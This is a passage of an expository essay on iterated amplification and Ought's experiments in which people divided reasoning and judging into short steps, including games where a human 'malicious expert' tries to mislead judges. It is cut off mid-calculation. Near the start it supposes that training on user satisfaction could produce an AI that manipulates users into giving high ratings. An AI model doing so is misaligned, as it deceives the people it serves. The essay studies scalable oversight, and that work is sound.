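# What slow and mixed results from dividing human reasoning imply for iterated amplification

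## What amplification needs from short steps, and the two readings of the evidence

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do tasks that no person can do alone, or even judge. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), devised it, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it in detail. The paper's examples of such tasks are making economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. Ordinary training fails on these tasks because nobody can demonstrate the right behaviour or reliably score an attempt. Waiting to see how a policy affects the economy takes years. Scoring something easier, such as how satisfied users say they are, could produce a system that manipulates its users into giving high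 ratings.

Iterated amplification is meant to build the missing training signal from small pieces of work that people can do, so it depends on whether hard thinking can be divided into such pieces. Between 2018 and 2020 Ought, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, asked people to work this way. Progress was slow and the results were mixed, and people who have looked at the results disagree about why.

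### One question, divided

Christiano's essay *capability amplification* (2016) gives a small example. Someone asks a question-answering system whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and it replies that it doesn't know. A person with twenty seconds to spare then asks the same system three easier questions: how solubility is measured, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The system answers that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble.

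Amplification makes a helper more capable by letting it pass subquestions to many copies of itself and combine their answers. At the start a person does the passing and combining, though a good enough model could later take over some of that work. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the composite of a person $H$ and several copies of a model $X$.

The composite is slower than the model inside it, since one question has become four. Distillation removes the slowness by training one fast model to reproduce what the amplified group produces. The trainers collect many questions together with the group's answers and train a new model to give those answers directly. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) compresses the whole scheme into a line: train a model $M$, again and again, to imitate a human who answers questions with access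 to $M$. In symbols, each round aims at

$$X_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n).$$

Suppose the next question is how to rank salt, sugar and baking soda by solubility. The person can now ask the new model for three pairwise comparisons, which it answers directly, and use them to rank the substances. This takes four questions, counting the original. Without distillation, each comparison would have needed its own three subquestions, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. With one more level, the full tree would have 40 questions, but the person and model would still handle only four. Iterated amplification repeats amplification and distillation in this way, starting each round from the model trained in the last one. The imaginary tree behind the model's answers grows exponentially, while the work in a single round stays roughly constant.

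Ajeya Cotra's introduction to the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero searches through possible moves to improve on its network's first guess, then trains the network to predict what the search would have found. Go has a winner, so the program can always find out whether it is improving, but a transit plan has no such test. Christiano and colleagues stress that in their method the goal exists only in how the person splits questions and weighs the answers.

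If distillation introduced no errors and the rounds continued forever, the result would be HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. *Capability amplification* reaches nearly the same object from the bottom up. It starts with a system that never answers. Amplifying that system once gives a person working alone, and amplifying again gives a person who can consult people working alone. The limit of this sequence matters because no number of rounds can produce a system that does something the limit cannot.

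Factored cognition is Ought's name for the general idea of doing a complex mental task in small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having fifteen minutes to answer a question, helped by a hundred copies of the reader who also have fifteen minutes each but run so fast that their answers arrive at once. Each copy then gets a hundred assistants too. Two levels of assistants bring the total to 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, and a third brings it to about 250,000 hours. It is hard to believe that so much labour could achieve no more than one person does in fifteen minutes, but it is unclear what 10,101 people could do about supersymmetry, Ought's example, if none of them had more than fifteen minutes to learn what it is.

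### Why the steps are short

The step budget is the time or amount of text that one worker is allowed for one piece of the work. Proposals range from twenty seconds to a day, and experiments usually allow ten or fifteen minutes. The definition of amplification does not require steps this short. If each helper could work for a month, there would be little controversy about whether people can divide up reasoning, since organisations already get a good deal out of people who work together for months.

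Training favours short steps because people have to do and record the work before a model can learn to imitate it. A thousand hours of paid work yields 6,000 recordings of ten-minute steps, or about six recordings of steps that take a working month. Christiano and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how many recordings a model needs. They tried their training loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and training used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the source of the decompositions per problem. Supplying 24,000 ten-minute steps would have taken people 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's working time. The same number of month-long steps would have taken 2,000 years. They warn that realistic tasks will need far more examples.

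Short steps are also attractive because other people can inspect them. Someone who thinks for a month accumulates hunches and half-formed plans that never reach paper, while someone who sees one question and has ten minutes to write an answer leaves a nearly complete record of what they were given and what they produced. The chapter *Factored Cognition* in Ought's 2022 tutorial on programming with language models mainly argues that dividing a task is a prerequisite for making a model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise.

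So the features that make a step useful for training also limit what the worker can understand while doing it, and the dispute is about this trade-off.

### Four claims that go by one name

People who call amplification plausible or implausible may have any of four claims in mind: that a suitable way to divide the task exists, that someone can find it, that the extra work it adds is manageable, and that the result stays trustworthy. Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false, and experiments with people provide much more evidence about some than about others.

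The most abstract requirement is existence, meaning that some arrangement of short steps can get a given task done within a given step budget. *Capability amplification* offers a case where there may be no such arrangement. Workers who have never met calculus, and who each last only one day, must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. Quite possibly, nothing could teach such a worker relativity in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across thousands of people who must write correct sentences about the theory without understanding it themselves. Christiano calls this sort of barrier an obstruction, a line between weaker and stronger systems that amplification can never take a system across. An experiment can establish existence for a particular task by succeeding at it, but a failure establishes very little, because the participants may have missed a way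 of dividing the task that would have worked.

Whether people or models can find the division is what an experiment with people tests most directly. It tests it for those participants, with that much practice. The toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues are no help here, as the paper says outright. A hand-written program did the splitting, by rules such as

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x)),$$

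which turns the question of where an item lands after $2k$ shuffles into two questions about $k$ shuffles. The model learned all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, so the training loop can work once somebody has a good decomposition in hand. The paper's appendix does sketch how one might divide a messier question, which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, into usefulness, cost and risks, and then usefulness into particular routes and groups of users, likely demand, and average speeds. It reads sensibly. Nobody in the paper carries it out.

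Overhead, the extra total work that division requires compared with one person doing the whole task, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. For Christiano and colleagues, the collaboration "just needs to help *at all*": if ten copies together do 10% better than one copy alone, the group's answers are still worth learning from. But they compare the group with a single helper on the same short step budget. Experimenters more naturally compare it with one person who works without interruption, and a group could do much worse than that person and still pass Christiano's test. People in an experiment also have to work through the entire tree, whereas iterated amplification carries out only one level per round and relies on distillation for the rest. The finished model need not reason in steps, since training discards the tree and the model may learn shortcuts that solve a problem whole.

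Overhead still matters. A 10% gain in one round is of little use if an obstruction stops the gains two rounds later, and a method that costs vastly more than its rivals will probably go unused however safe it is. But a measured ratio of hours is not enough to determine whether a method is affordable, because that also depends on the price of a copy.

Iterated amplification is meant to produce answers that people can trust, and cooperative experiments test this claim least. If an answer needs three subanswers, each independently right 95% of the time, all three are right 86% of the time; with nine, all are right only 63% of the time. Checking can correct some of these errors. A harder problem is that one persuasive falsehood low in the tree may pass upwards because the workers above it see too little to recognise it. Volunteers solving puzzles together have no motive to plant such a falsehood,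 so their success would be weak evidence that the method can stop one. An experimenter who wants to test trust has to pay somebody to mislead, as Ought later did, and even then learns only about human deceivers, not about the errors that distillation might introduce.

### The tacit-skill reading

On one reading of the human results, the work went badly because much of what makes people competent cannot be divided into short steps. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved a few hundred easier problems and gained a sense of which approach suits which problem. The student can use that sense but cannot write it down in a form that would give it to someone else in ten minutes. Tacit skill is competence of this kind, which its owner can exercise but cannot fully put into words or rules. Short steps leave room for some of it, such as a native speaker's ability to tell at a glance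 that a sentence sounds wrong. They exclude the skill that a worker would have built up on the task itself, and the judgement that needs the whole task in view at once. Better software for passing notes will not help much if the notes never contained what matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, has raised a related objection. He doubts that any number of one-day workers who can't grasp an idea could make good use of it together.

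### The tools-and-budgets reading

On the other reading, the slow and mixed results come from limits in software, practice, time and money, all of which can improve. In a July 2018 progress report, Ought said that Mosaic, its web app for dividing questions, had a number of usability issues and could not yet schedule work among several users. The group had run only informal tests in which one person played every part, and it planned a first trial with about five people to see how much harder the work becomes when each of them is truly isolated. Most skills look poor at such an early stage. Supporters can also point to advantages that copies of a model would have over any human team. As Christiano and colleagues note, the copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no office politics or conflicting incentives. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher,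 answers that businesses have had decades and strong financial reasons to get good at dividing mental work, and mostly haven't.

### Where the predictions part

A poor result alone does little to show which reading is right, because both fit it equally well. The two readings lead to different predictions about what should happen when the conditions change.

| If this changes | Tacit-skill reading | Tools-and-budgets reading |
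|---|---|---|
| Steps get longer | Little gain until one worker has time to grasp most of the task, then a jump | Early and steady gains, as less of each step goes on catching up |
| Workers get practice | Notes and coordination improve, then progress stalls well short of a skilled person working alone | The gap keeps narrowing as workers learn how to split tasks and hand them on |
| Copies become cheap | More attempts and more checking, but no progress on a piece that no single copy can do | Large gains, because overhead that was ruinous at human wages stops mattering |
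| The task relies more on an overall impression | The gap widens, even with good tools and little to read | The gap follows the amount of material to pass on, whatever kind of judgement the task needs |

The row on longer steps is less decisive than it looks, since everyone expects longer steps to help. In a crude model, a worker has a step budget of $b$ minutes and spends the first $r$ catching up before doing anything useful. The group then needs $b/(b-r)$ times as many hours as the useful work alone would take. With $r = 8$, ten-minute steps multiply the hours by five, twenty-minute steps by about 1.7, and hour-long steps by about 1.15. On the tools-and-budgets reading, something like this curve is right, and better notes reduce $r$ further. On the tacit-skill reading, $r$ for a hard task is weeks or years, most of it spent acquiring a feel for the problem, and no notes will shorten it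 much. Any budget from ten minutes to a day would then run out before the worker did anything useful. The two readings differ mainly on how big $r$ is and whether anything other than time reduces it.

Copies of a model cost less than people and are in principle a cleaner test, but a model may also know more than the person it replaces, or read a hundred pages in the time a person reads one. If a group of models does well, that may be partly because of what each model could already do alone, so the fair comparison is with a single copy of the same model given the same total computation.

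The last row may be the most telling, but it is hard to interpret. Tasks that call for an overall impression, such as judging a novel, also tend to involve a lot of text, so the two readings will often predict the same failure. Testing between them would take tasks that mostly have one of these features without the other. A chess position can be described in a few lines, yet a strong player's view of it is hard to put into words. A long commercial contract runs to hundreds of pages, but a reader can check many of its clauses nearly one at a time. If divided work does badly on the chess position and well on the contract, that would support the tacit-skill reading, while the reverse result would support the tools-and-budgets reading.

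## Experiments in which people divided a problem into short turns

In the autumn of 2018, Ought ran two studies in which groups of people worked on programming puzzles and reading comprehension questions. These tasks call for some insight as well as some reading, so they separate the two interpretations less cleanly than a chess position and a contract would. Both studies tested factored generation, meaning that the participants divided the work of producing an answer. Participants spent about 100 hours in total, split evenly between the two studies (Ought 2018).

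The studies restricted people in different ways. In Relay, a player had ten minutes but could see the whole problem and everything earlier players had left. In Mosaic, a participant usually had 90 seconds and saw one question from a tree of questions.

### Relay

Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor of Christiano's 2018 paper, came up with the game, in which one player works on a programming problem for ten minutes, then hands notes and code to a fresh player, and so on until somebody finds the answer. Shlegeris expected the length of a turn to matter a great deal. He thought ten-second turns would be impossible and two-week turns much easier. He guessed that building the visible part of a web application in ten-minute turns would take less than twice as long as usual, because each step follows obviously from the last. But he doubted that any number of ten-minute copies of himself could translate a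 complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools. He admitted that this example was unfair, since he would be slow at it anyway.

Ben Goldhaber built and ran Ought's version from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players kept notes in a shared Google document and wrote code in an online editor. Nobody told them how to divide the work. The website checks answers automatically, which made it clear whether a chain had succeeded.

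About 100 programmers worked on 40 problems and solved four. On one of the four, Prize Strings, three players in a row quickly built on the work they found and got the right answer in at most half an hour. Seven people improved a heavily mathematical solution to another problem, Empty Chairs, without finishing it. A third problem, A Scoop of Blancmange, had 13 attempts and counts as a failure because the final answer was wrong by 0.00000001.

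One player later compared the game to returning to a project after a break and having to work out again what you were doing because your notes were poor. On some problems this player could follow the solution so far and add to it. Others came with a ten-page document recording everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and in a few cases reading it took the entire turn. The time limit and other people's half-finished work also made the turns stressful.

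The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a definite job to do. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the larger problem. Factored cognition needs pieces like this. But an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that a primality test would help. The account is therefore good evidence that people can carry out a well-specified step in a short turn, but weaker evidence that they can specify the step in one.

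Players developed some habits for passing work on. They used square brackets and strikethrough to mark which notes the next person should read, and in at least one document they proposed setting turns aside for tidying up. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, some players spent their turns cleaning up notes and writing out next steps. Ought found three strategies that seemed helpful: planning for the next player's turn, writing tests for parts of the problem, and keeping a list that separated tasks ready to start from tasks that were still too vague. Goldhaber's lessons for software were that players needed a way to hide details the next person could do without, and that anyone handing out a subtask should first decide what it must return.

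### The chain of 41 players

The longest chain had 41 players and worked on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, which is almost certainly Project Euler's *Step Numbers*. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The task is to count the numbers below $10^{40}$ that are both.

Checking the candidates one at a time would take far too long, but a program can build the numbers digit by digit. To work out how many ways there are to complete a partly built number, it needs to know only the current digit, how many digits are still to come, and which digits have already appeared. The programmer Stephan Brumme, in *Problem 178*, uses ten yes-or-no marks to record the digits that have appeared. There are then

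$$2^{10} \times 10 \times 40 = 409{,}600$$

possible situations, and his program finds the answer in under a hundredth of a second. Project Euler rates the puzzle's difficulty at 55 out of 100.

The players in the chain had code with the same sort of marks, and they made substantial progress. But one line set the mark for a number's first digit to "no", as if that digit had not appeared. The error was still there when the code reached the last player, and it probably kept the chain from getting the answer.

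The bug that people missed was easy to overlook. If a step number starts with 5 and contains every digit, it must pass through 5 again on its way between 0 and 9, and the program then marks the 5 correctly. The same is true of every first digit except 9. If this was the only bug, the program missed only numbers that start with 9 and never return to it. Its total would have been several per cent too low but would not have looked wrong.

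A team with a rule that somebody must always try the smallest case could have found the bug in one turn, because exactly one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and the faulty program would have counted none. On the tools-and-budgets reading, the players lacked a habit that they could have learned. Someone who favours the tacit-skill reading could answer that a programmer who has spent two hours on a piece of code has a feel for which parts to distrust, and that the 41 players never acquired it. The result does not show which explanation is right, because the players had neither the habit nor the two hours.

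Such errors are also more likely in longer chains. If each turn had a 2% chance of leaving a bug that nobody later caught, a chain of 41 turns would have a 56% chance of containing at least one. People working alone also write bugs, but they know which lines they wrote in a hurry. Ought noted that players who were strangers found it hard to be confident in the earlier work, and that bugs did get in.

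### Seventy minutes per problem

Four solutions out of 40 sounds like a poor result, but the players had little time for each problem. Ought counted 98 people who signed up, 281 attempts and about 47 hours of work, while a later tally has 103 players and 48 hours. An "attempt" must be a single turn, since 47 hours divided by 281 is almost exactly ten minutes. The average problem therefore received

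$$\frac{281 \times 10}{40} \approx 70 \text{ minutes}$$

of work from everybody combined. The organisers estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes. Many problems thus got little more time than a single person would use, and some got less.

The work was also unevenly spread. Only 25 of the problems had at least five turns, so each of the other 15 got 40 minutes or less. The chain of 41 turns took nearly seven hours. Many of the unsolved problems are better described as abandoned, so they are weak evidence about whether ten-minute turns could have solved them.

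A simple calculation gives an idea of how small a slowdown could explain the result. Suppose that every problem got exactly 70 minutes, that the times one person would need are spread evenly between 20 and 90 minutes, and that dividing the work multiplies those times by $k$. The players then finish a problem only if one person could do it in $70/k$ minutes, and the share they finish is

$$\frac{70/k - 20}{70}.$$

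With no slowdown, they would finish about 29 of the 40 problems. If division doubled the time needed, they would finish about nine, and if it tripled the time, only two. They solved four, which corresponds to a slowdown factor of about 2.6. In the catching-up model from the previous section, a slowdown that large means players spent about six minutes of each ten-minute turn getting oriented, which roughly fits the player's account.

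These results don't show that the slowdown was 2.6, because the time was not equal and the players' abilities varied. Some of the unsolved problems might have been impossible for any number of players working ten minutes each. But the success rate would be about as low if dividing the work only made it two or three times slower. The chain of 41 is better evidence about whether division makes some problems impossible, because its players had more than four times the longest estimate of the time one person would need. Even that chain may have come within one line of succeeding.

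A better study would have given the same problems to similar people working alone. Without that comparison, the 20 to 90 minutes is only an estimate, and how much dividing the problems hurt performance is unknown. Ought also acknowledged that some participants couldn't have solved the problems even without interruption. When such a person makes no progress in ten minutes, the short turn may not be the reason.

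The players had little practice either. People usually needed several turns to learn to leave the problem in better shape for the next person instead of pushing ahead as far as they could. About 100 people took 281 turns, an average of fewer than three each. A smaller group took many of those turns, so the typical newcomer probably took fewer still, and most players must have stopped before they had learned the game.

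By the end of 2018 Ought had begun runs with fixed teams, though it later set Relay aside. Ought judged that Relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone, but nobody had made a rigorous comparison. Goldhaber did not think much could be concluded about the larger question, and he could not tell whether the problems, the make-up of the teams or the software had caused the difficulty.

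### Mosaic

Relay's players all knew which problem they were solving, but participants working on a subquestion in Mosaic, Ought's web app, could not see the larger problem. A participant opened a workspace containing one question and either answered it or wrote subquestions for other people to answer. A participant then used those answers to answer the original question.

In July 2018 Ought expected that a human manager could hand out the tasks. This was harder for the manager than Ought had thought, and the programmer Zak Miller added an automatic scheduler. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, divided effort evenly among the main questions, and made sure people dealt with subquestions before returning to the question above them. Each workspace also had a time budget, and participants could pass part of it on to a subquestion.

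Ought then ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university admissions test. The participants could surely have answered SAT questions alone, so Mosaic avoids one of Relay's main weaknesses, which is that a group might have failed because its members were unable to do the task.

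According to Ought, questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when people divided the work. That is at least 12 times as long at both the low and high ends of the ranges. It is unclear whether the one to two hours measure total labour or elapsed time. If several people worked on a question for that long, the labour increased by even more.

The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted, and they were again short of time. In the second session, seven to ten people had an hour for five questions, so each question could receive at most 84 to 120 minutes of labour, and less in practice because they spent some of the hour discussing strategy. If a question needed one to two hours of labour, a group could easily run out of time even if it was able to do every step. Ought thought that the participants could have solved many or all of the questions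 with more time.

Most of the sessions allowed 90 seconds per workspace, which is an extremely small step budget. An SAT passage runs to several hundred words, so a participant who read one carefully would have had little or no time left to answer. In the catching-up model, a factor of 12 means that people spent about 82 of every 90 seconds reading, getting oriented and writing for others, and fewer than eight on useful work. If those 82 seconds stayed the same, five-minute turns would reduce the factor to about 1.4, which is roughly the kind of improvement the tools-and-budgets reading predicts. Running the same questions with both turn lengths would have been an easy way to test that prediction.

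Ought chose to switch from limiting time to limiting how much text could enter and leave each workspace, for example to 400 characters, or about 70 words. A 90-second clock forces people to divide the work, but it also makes them frantic, which might make the problem harder than it needs to be. The group became more optimistic about text limits, which would let a participant think for as long as necessary about very little material.

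A time limit rules out slow thought, even about a single sentence, whereas a character limit lets people use any skill they can apply to 70 words, including tacit skill, but rules out judgements that require seeing the whole passage. If people did well under the character limit and badly under the time limit, the earlier failures would be due more to hurry than to isolation. But recordings for training would cost more if each one took a person an hour.

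Mosaic had no solo control; the 5 to 10 minutes was a general figure for how long such questions take. The participants had somewhat more practice than most of Relay's players, but even those who attended every session had at most seven hours. They had not settled basic rules, such as whether to use up a time budget or return what they didn't need. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, later explained that its early experiments were meant to get feedback on the setup, "not to gather object-level data", and that they changed a lot from week to week. That is a sensible way to develop a method, but it makes it hard to treat the seven sessions as measurements of the same thing.

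Ought hesitated to draw any conclusion about feasibility, but wrote in its year-end update that, if pressed, it would call factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with a bit more practice and more time per question, but thought the experiments had probably not yet reached the central difficulty. Someone who believes that tacit skill cannot be divided could accept all of this, because answering an SAT question requires no skill that takes years of practice at the task to build.

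### Oracles and the size of the tree

More time per question would not have solved the problem of scale. Eight people taking 90-second turns get 320 turns in an hour. If every question leads to three subquestions, the tree contains 364 questions by its sixth level, so the group could not visit every question even once in that time. The 121 questions above the bottom level would also need a second visit to combine the answers to their subquestions.

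Ought responded by adding "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. An oracle answered subquestions that people could clearly have handled by dividing them further. The ordinary participants could then spend a short session testing division on the branches where it seemed most likely to fail, without working through all the easy ones.

A tree completed with oracles is weaker evidence that division works than one completed without them. If someone wrongly judges a branch to be easy and gives it to an oracle, the experiment skips the place where division would have failed. An oracle also knows the whole passage, so when asked what a paragraph is about, it might emphasise the detail that matters for the main question, which an isolated participant would have had no reason to notice. Success would then depend partly on the understanding of the whole that the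 method is supposed to make unnecessary. A failure is more informative, because the ordinary participants failed even with this help.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that, after a few experiments, the group concluded that producing answers to interesting questions in this way needed "extremely large trees of work". Oracles could stand in for whole subtrees, but somebody still had to choose which branches to examine. One option was to let an adversary choose, and reward the adversary for finding a case where division failed. This was already close to factored evaluation, in which people divide the work of judging answers, and Ought switched to it in March 2019.

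## Experiments in which people divided the judging of an answer

Ought had three other reasons for the switch besides the size of the trees. Experts and trained models can already answer many questions well, and there is little point in rebuilding their answers from short steps if people can check them instead. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it. Anyone can confirm that a completed Sudoku is right, however long it took to fill in. Finally, factored generation gives a model demonstrations to copy, but if the model can't copy them exactly, they don't show which of its imperfect attempts is better. A judge who picks the better of two answers supplies that information, and training can use it as a reward.

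The switch also changed which work was divided into short steps. In factored evaluation, an expert produces the answer in one go, using whatever intuition they have, and only the judging is divided. Someone who holds the tacit-skill reading can accept this except when a judgement itself requires seeing the whole task.

### An honest expert and a malicious one

Ought's first version was a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to answer a question about a review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review (a little over 100 words). Two experts who could read all of it each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing.

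When a judge asked a question, both experts answered it, and a new judge with the same reading limit decided which answer was honest. That judge could ask questions too, so a branch ended only when a judge felt able to choose without asking any. The experts could lie about everything except quotations and their positions in the review.

Unlike the earlier experiments, this game tests trust. But after several months Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer, partly because the trees took so long to finish. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on a tree with 42 subquestions, and after more than two months nobody had settled the original question. Much of that time may have been spent waiting for the next person to take a turn. Still, if the average assignment took ten minutes, people had worked for more than 32 hours on a question that someone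 could answer by reading one album review.

Ought's remedy was a variant called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This lets trees finish, but it relies on the honest expert knowing which branch contains the malicious expert's mistake. That assumption has problems, which are described later in this section.

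Ought had also hoped that participants would find good ways of questioning the experts as they played, but they mostly found tricks that suited these particular rules and album reviews. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested always asking the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the answers, and then following it. Others had the experts state probabilities, or split each answer into separate claims with evidence for each. Ought thought none of these strategies was sufficient. Its own staff also found the problem hard, and it concluded that a few people would need to concentrate on strategy instead of many people trying occasionally.

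Even skilled players sometimes misread a question, and a malicious expert may need only one such mistake. Ought therefore began to use ensembling, giving the same piece to several workers and combining their answers to reduce errors.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought's next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published in January 2020, replaced the free questioning with a complete argument that an expert wrote in advance. The expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. The same expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, giving subclaims to support it and quotations from the review to support each subclaim. A second expert picked out quotations meant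 to undermine each step, even when the claim was true.

Each judge saw one step without the others. Some judges saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and gave the probability that it was true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and gave the probability that the main claim was true if all the subclaims were. For comparison, Ought collected judgments of the bare claim (depth 0) and of the claim with quotations attached directly to it (depth 1). The full trees, with subclaims, were depth 2 and had 4.2 steps on average.

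The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Of the judgments, 1,552 were about steps in the depth-2 trees, or about 7.5 per step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. To decide whether a step passed, it compared a chosen percentile of the judges' probabilities with a chosen threshold.

Without an argument, the judges did no better than chance. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. Any success at greater depth therefore had to come from the arguments.

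Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, and then about recall, the share of true claims that are accepted. The first three rows of the table show the best recall Ought found at each depth with precision above 0.8, using settings it chose after seeing the data. The last three rows show depth 2 at other settings.

| Depth | Percentile used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
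|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim without reading anything would give an accuracy of 0.51. The settings in the last two rows are barely better than that, and Ought found few settings with both high precision and high accuracy.

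The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 matters most for iterated amplification, because it is the study's only test of whether dividing an argument further helps. The method accepted nine true claims and two false ones at depth 1, and ten true claims and one false one at depth 2. This is no real difference, as Ought acknowledged, and some of the depth-2 judges had the advantage of seeing up to 600 characters of evidence instead of 400.

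The best setting at depth 2 was in effect an odd rule. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is almost exactly the lowest judgment, so a step passed if even its most sceptical judge gave it more than about 23%. This worked because judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. The average probability was above 50% for most steps, even those with false claims that the experts had invented, so the information came mostly from the doubts of one or two people. But a rule that depends on the lowest judgment gets stricter as judges are added. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments. If they were independent, a recall of 0.42 means that each judgment on a true claim exceeded the threshold about 97% of the time, and with 20 judges per step instead of 7.5 the recall would fall to about 0.10. Adding people to an ensemble is supposed to make the result more reliable,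 so a larger study could not use this setting.

### Where the judges went wrong

Ought examined the mistakes at the middle setting (25th percentile, threshold 50%) and counted nine false claims accepted and 12 true claims rejected.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None of them shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, though together they sound sufficient. He was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The critic of the argument could see the gap but couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations in reply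 and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

Short quotations could also mislead. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations supporting it the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The details that made this clear, such as one of them having finished college, were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a reply could include only 200 characters of quotation.

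These mistakes mostly support the tools-and-budgets reading. Ought proposed letting critics make their own claims, training the judges better and simplifying the steps. These are ordinary improvements, but Ought had not tried any of them.

The rejected true claims are better evidence for the tacit-skill reading. The most common cause of rejection, in six of the 12 cases, was ambiguous or indirect evidence. In one review, the critic suggests that a film is good without saying so. He describes Ruth, a decent woman who deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a friendly stranger in a bar. No single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, but a reader of the whole paragraph can tell that the critic likes it. Another review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that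 make a film avant-garde without using the word. Ought counted these cases among those that may reflect fundamental limits of small trees.

It is less clear that these failures reflect a limit of short steps. The paragraph about Ruth has roughly 750 characters, nearly four times what an expert could quote in support of a subclaim, but it takes less than a minute to read. A judge would need the whole paragraph, but not the rest of the review or years of film criticism. In Ought's list of causes, only one of the six trees failed because of indirect evidence alone. In the other five, the expert who built the tree had also made some other mistake, such as defining a claim poorly or making a subclaim too specific. Perhaps the experts made those mistakes because the evidence was so hard to compress. An experiment could test this by showing some judges the whole paragraph and giving others one sentence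 each.

The study has further weaknesses, most of which Ought listed itself. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the trees, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees, so a random sample of claims would probably have been harder. Some judges saw several steps of the same tree, although Ought asked about this and discarded the judgments of anyone who said it had influenced them. The instructions also changed slightly during the study.

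A more serious gap is that nobody judged a whole tree. All the text in a typical tree comes to about 2,000 characters, which one person could read in two minutes. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much accuracy the judges lost by working separately. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a later experiment in which judges saw everything the experts wrote. Judges who had not read a story chose between two answers to a question about it. They did significantly better after a debate between members of New York University's debate team than after hearing from a single advocate who might be arguing for the wrong answer. So people can judge a text they haven't read when skilled opponents argue about it. But the tasks differ too much to use this result to estimate how much accuracy Ought's judges lost.

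### Multiplying the steps

A recall of 0.42 sounds as if the judges could make little of the arguments. They may have been better than that, because a tree passes only if all its steps pass. If each step in a tree for a true claim passes independently with probability $p$, then with 4.2 steps

$$p^{4.2} = 0.42, \qquad p = 0.42^{1/4.2} \approx 0.81.$$

So judges who approve a sound step about 81% of the time would produce the observed recall. If they approved sound steps 97.5% of the time, the recall would be 0.90. On this calculation, fairly ordinary carelessness could explain the result, even if no step was too hard for the judges.

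The steps were probably not independent, because a badly worded main claim can make several of them fail at once. When failures cluster like this, the same recall corresponds to a lower success rate per step, somewhere between 42% and 81%.

Deeper trees make the multiplication worse. Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would reliably settle more kinds of claim than a depth-2 tree could. The depth-2 trees had one top step and an average of 3.2 subclaims. If every subclaim had another 3.2 beneath it, and so on down, a depth-5 tree would have

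$$1 + 3.2 + 3.2^2 + 3.2^3 + 3.2^4 \approx 152$$

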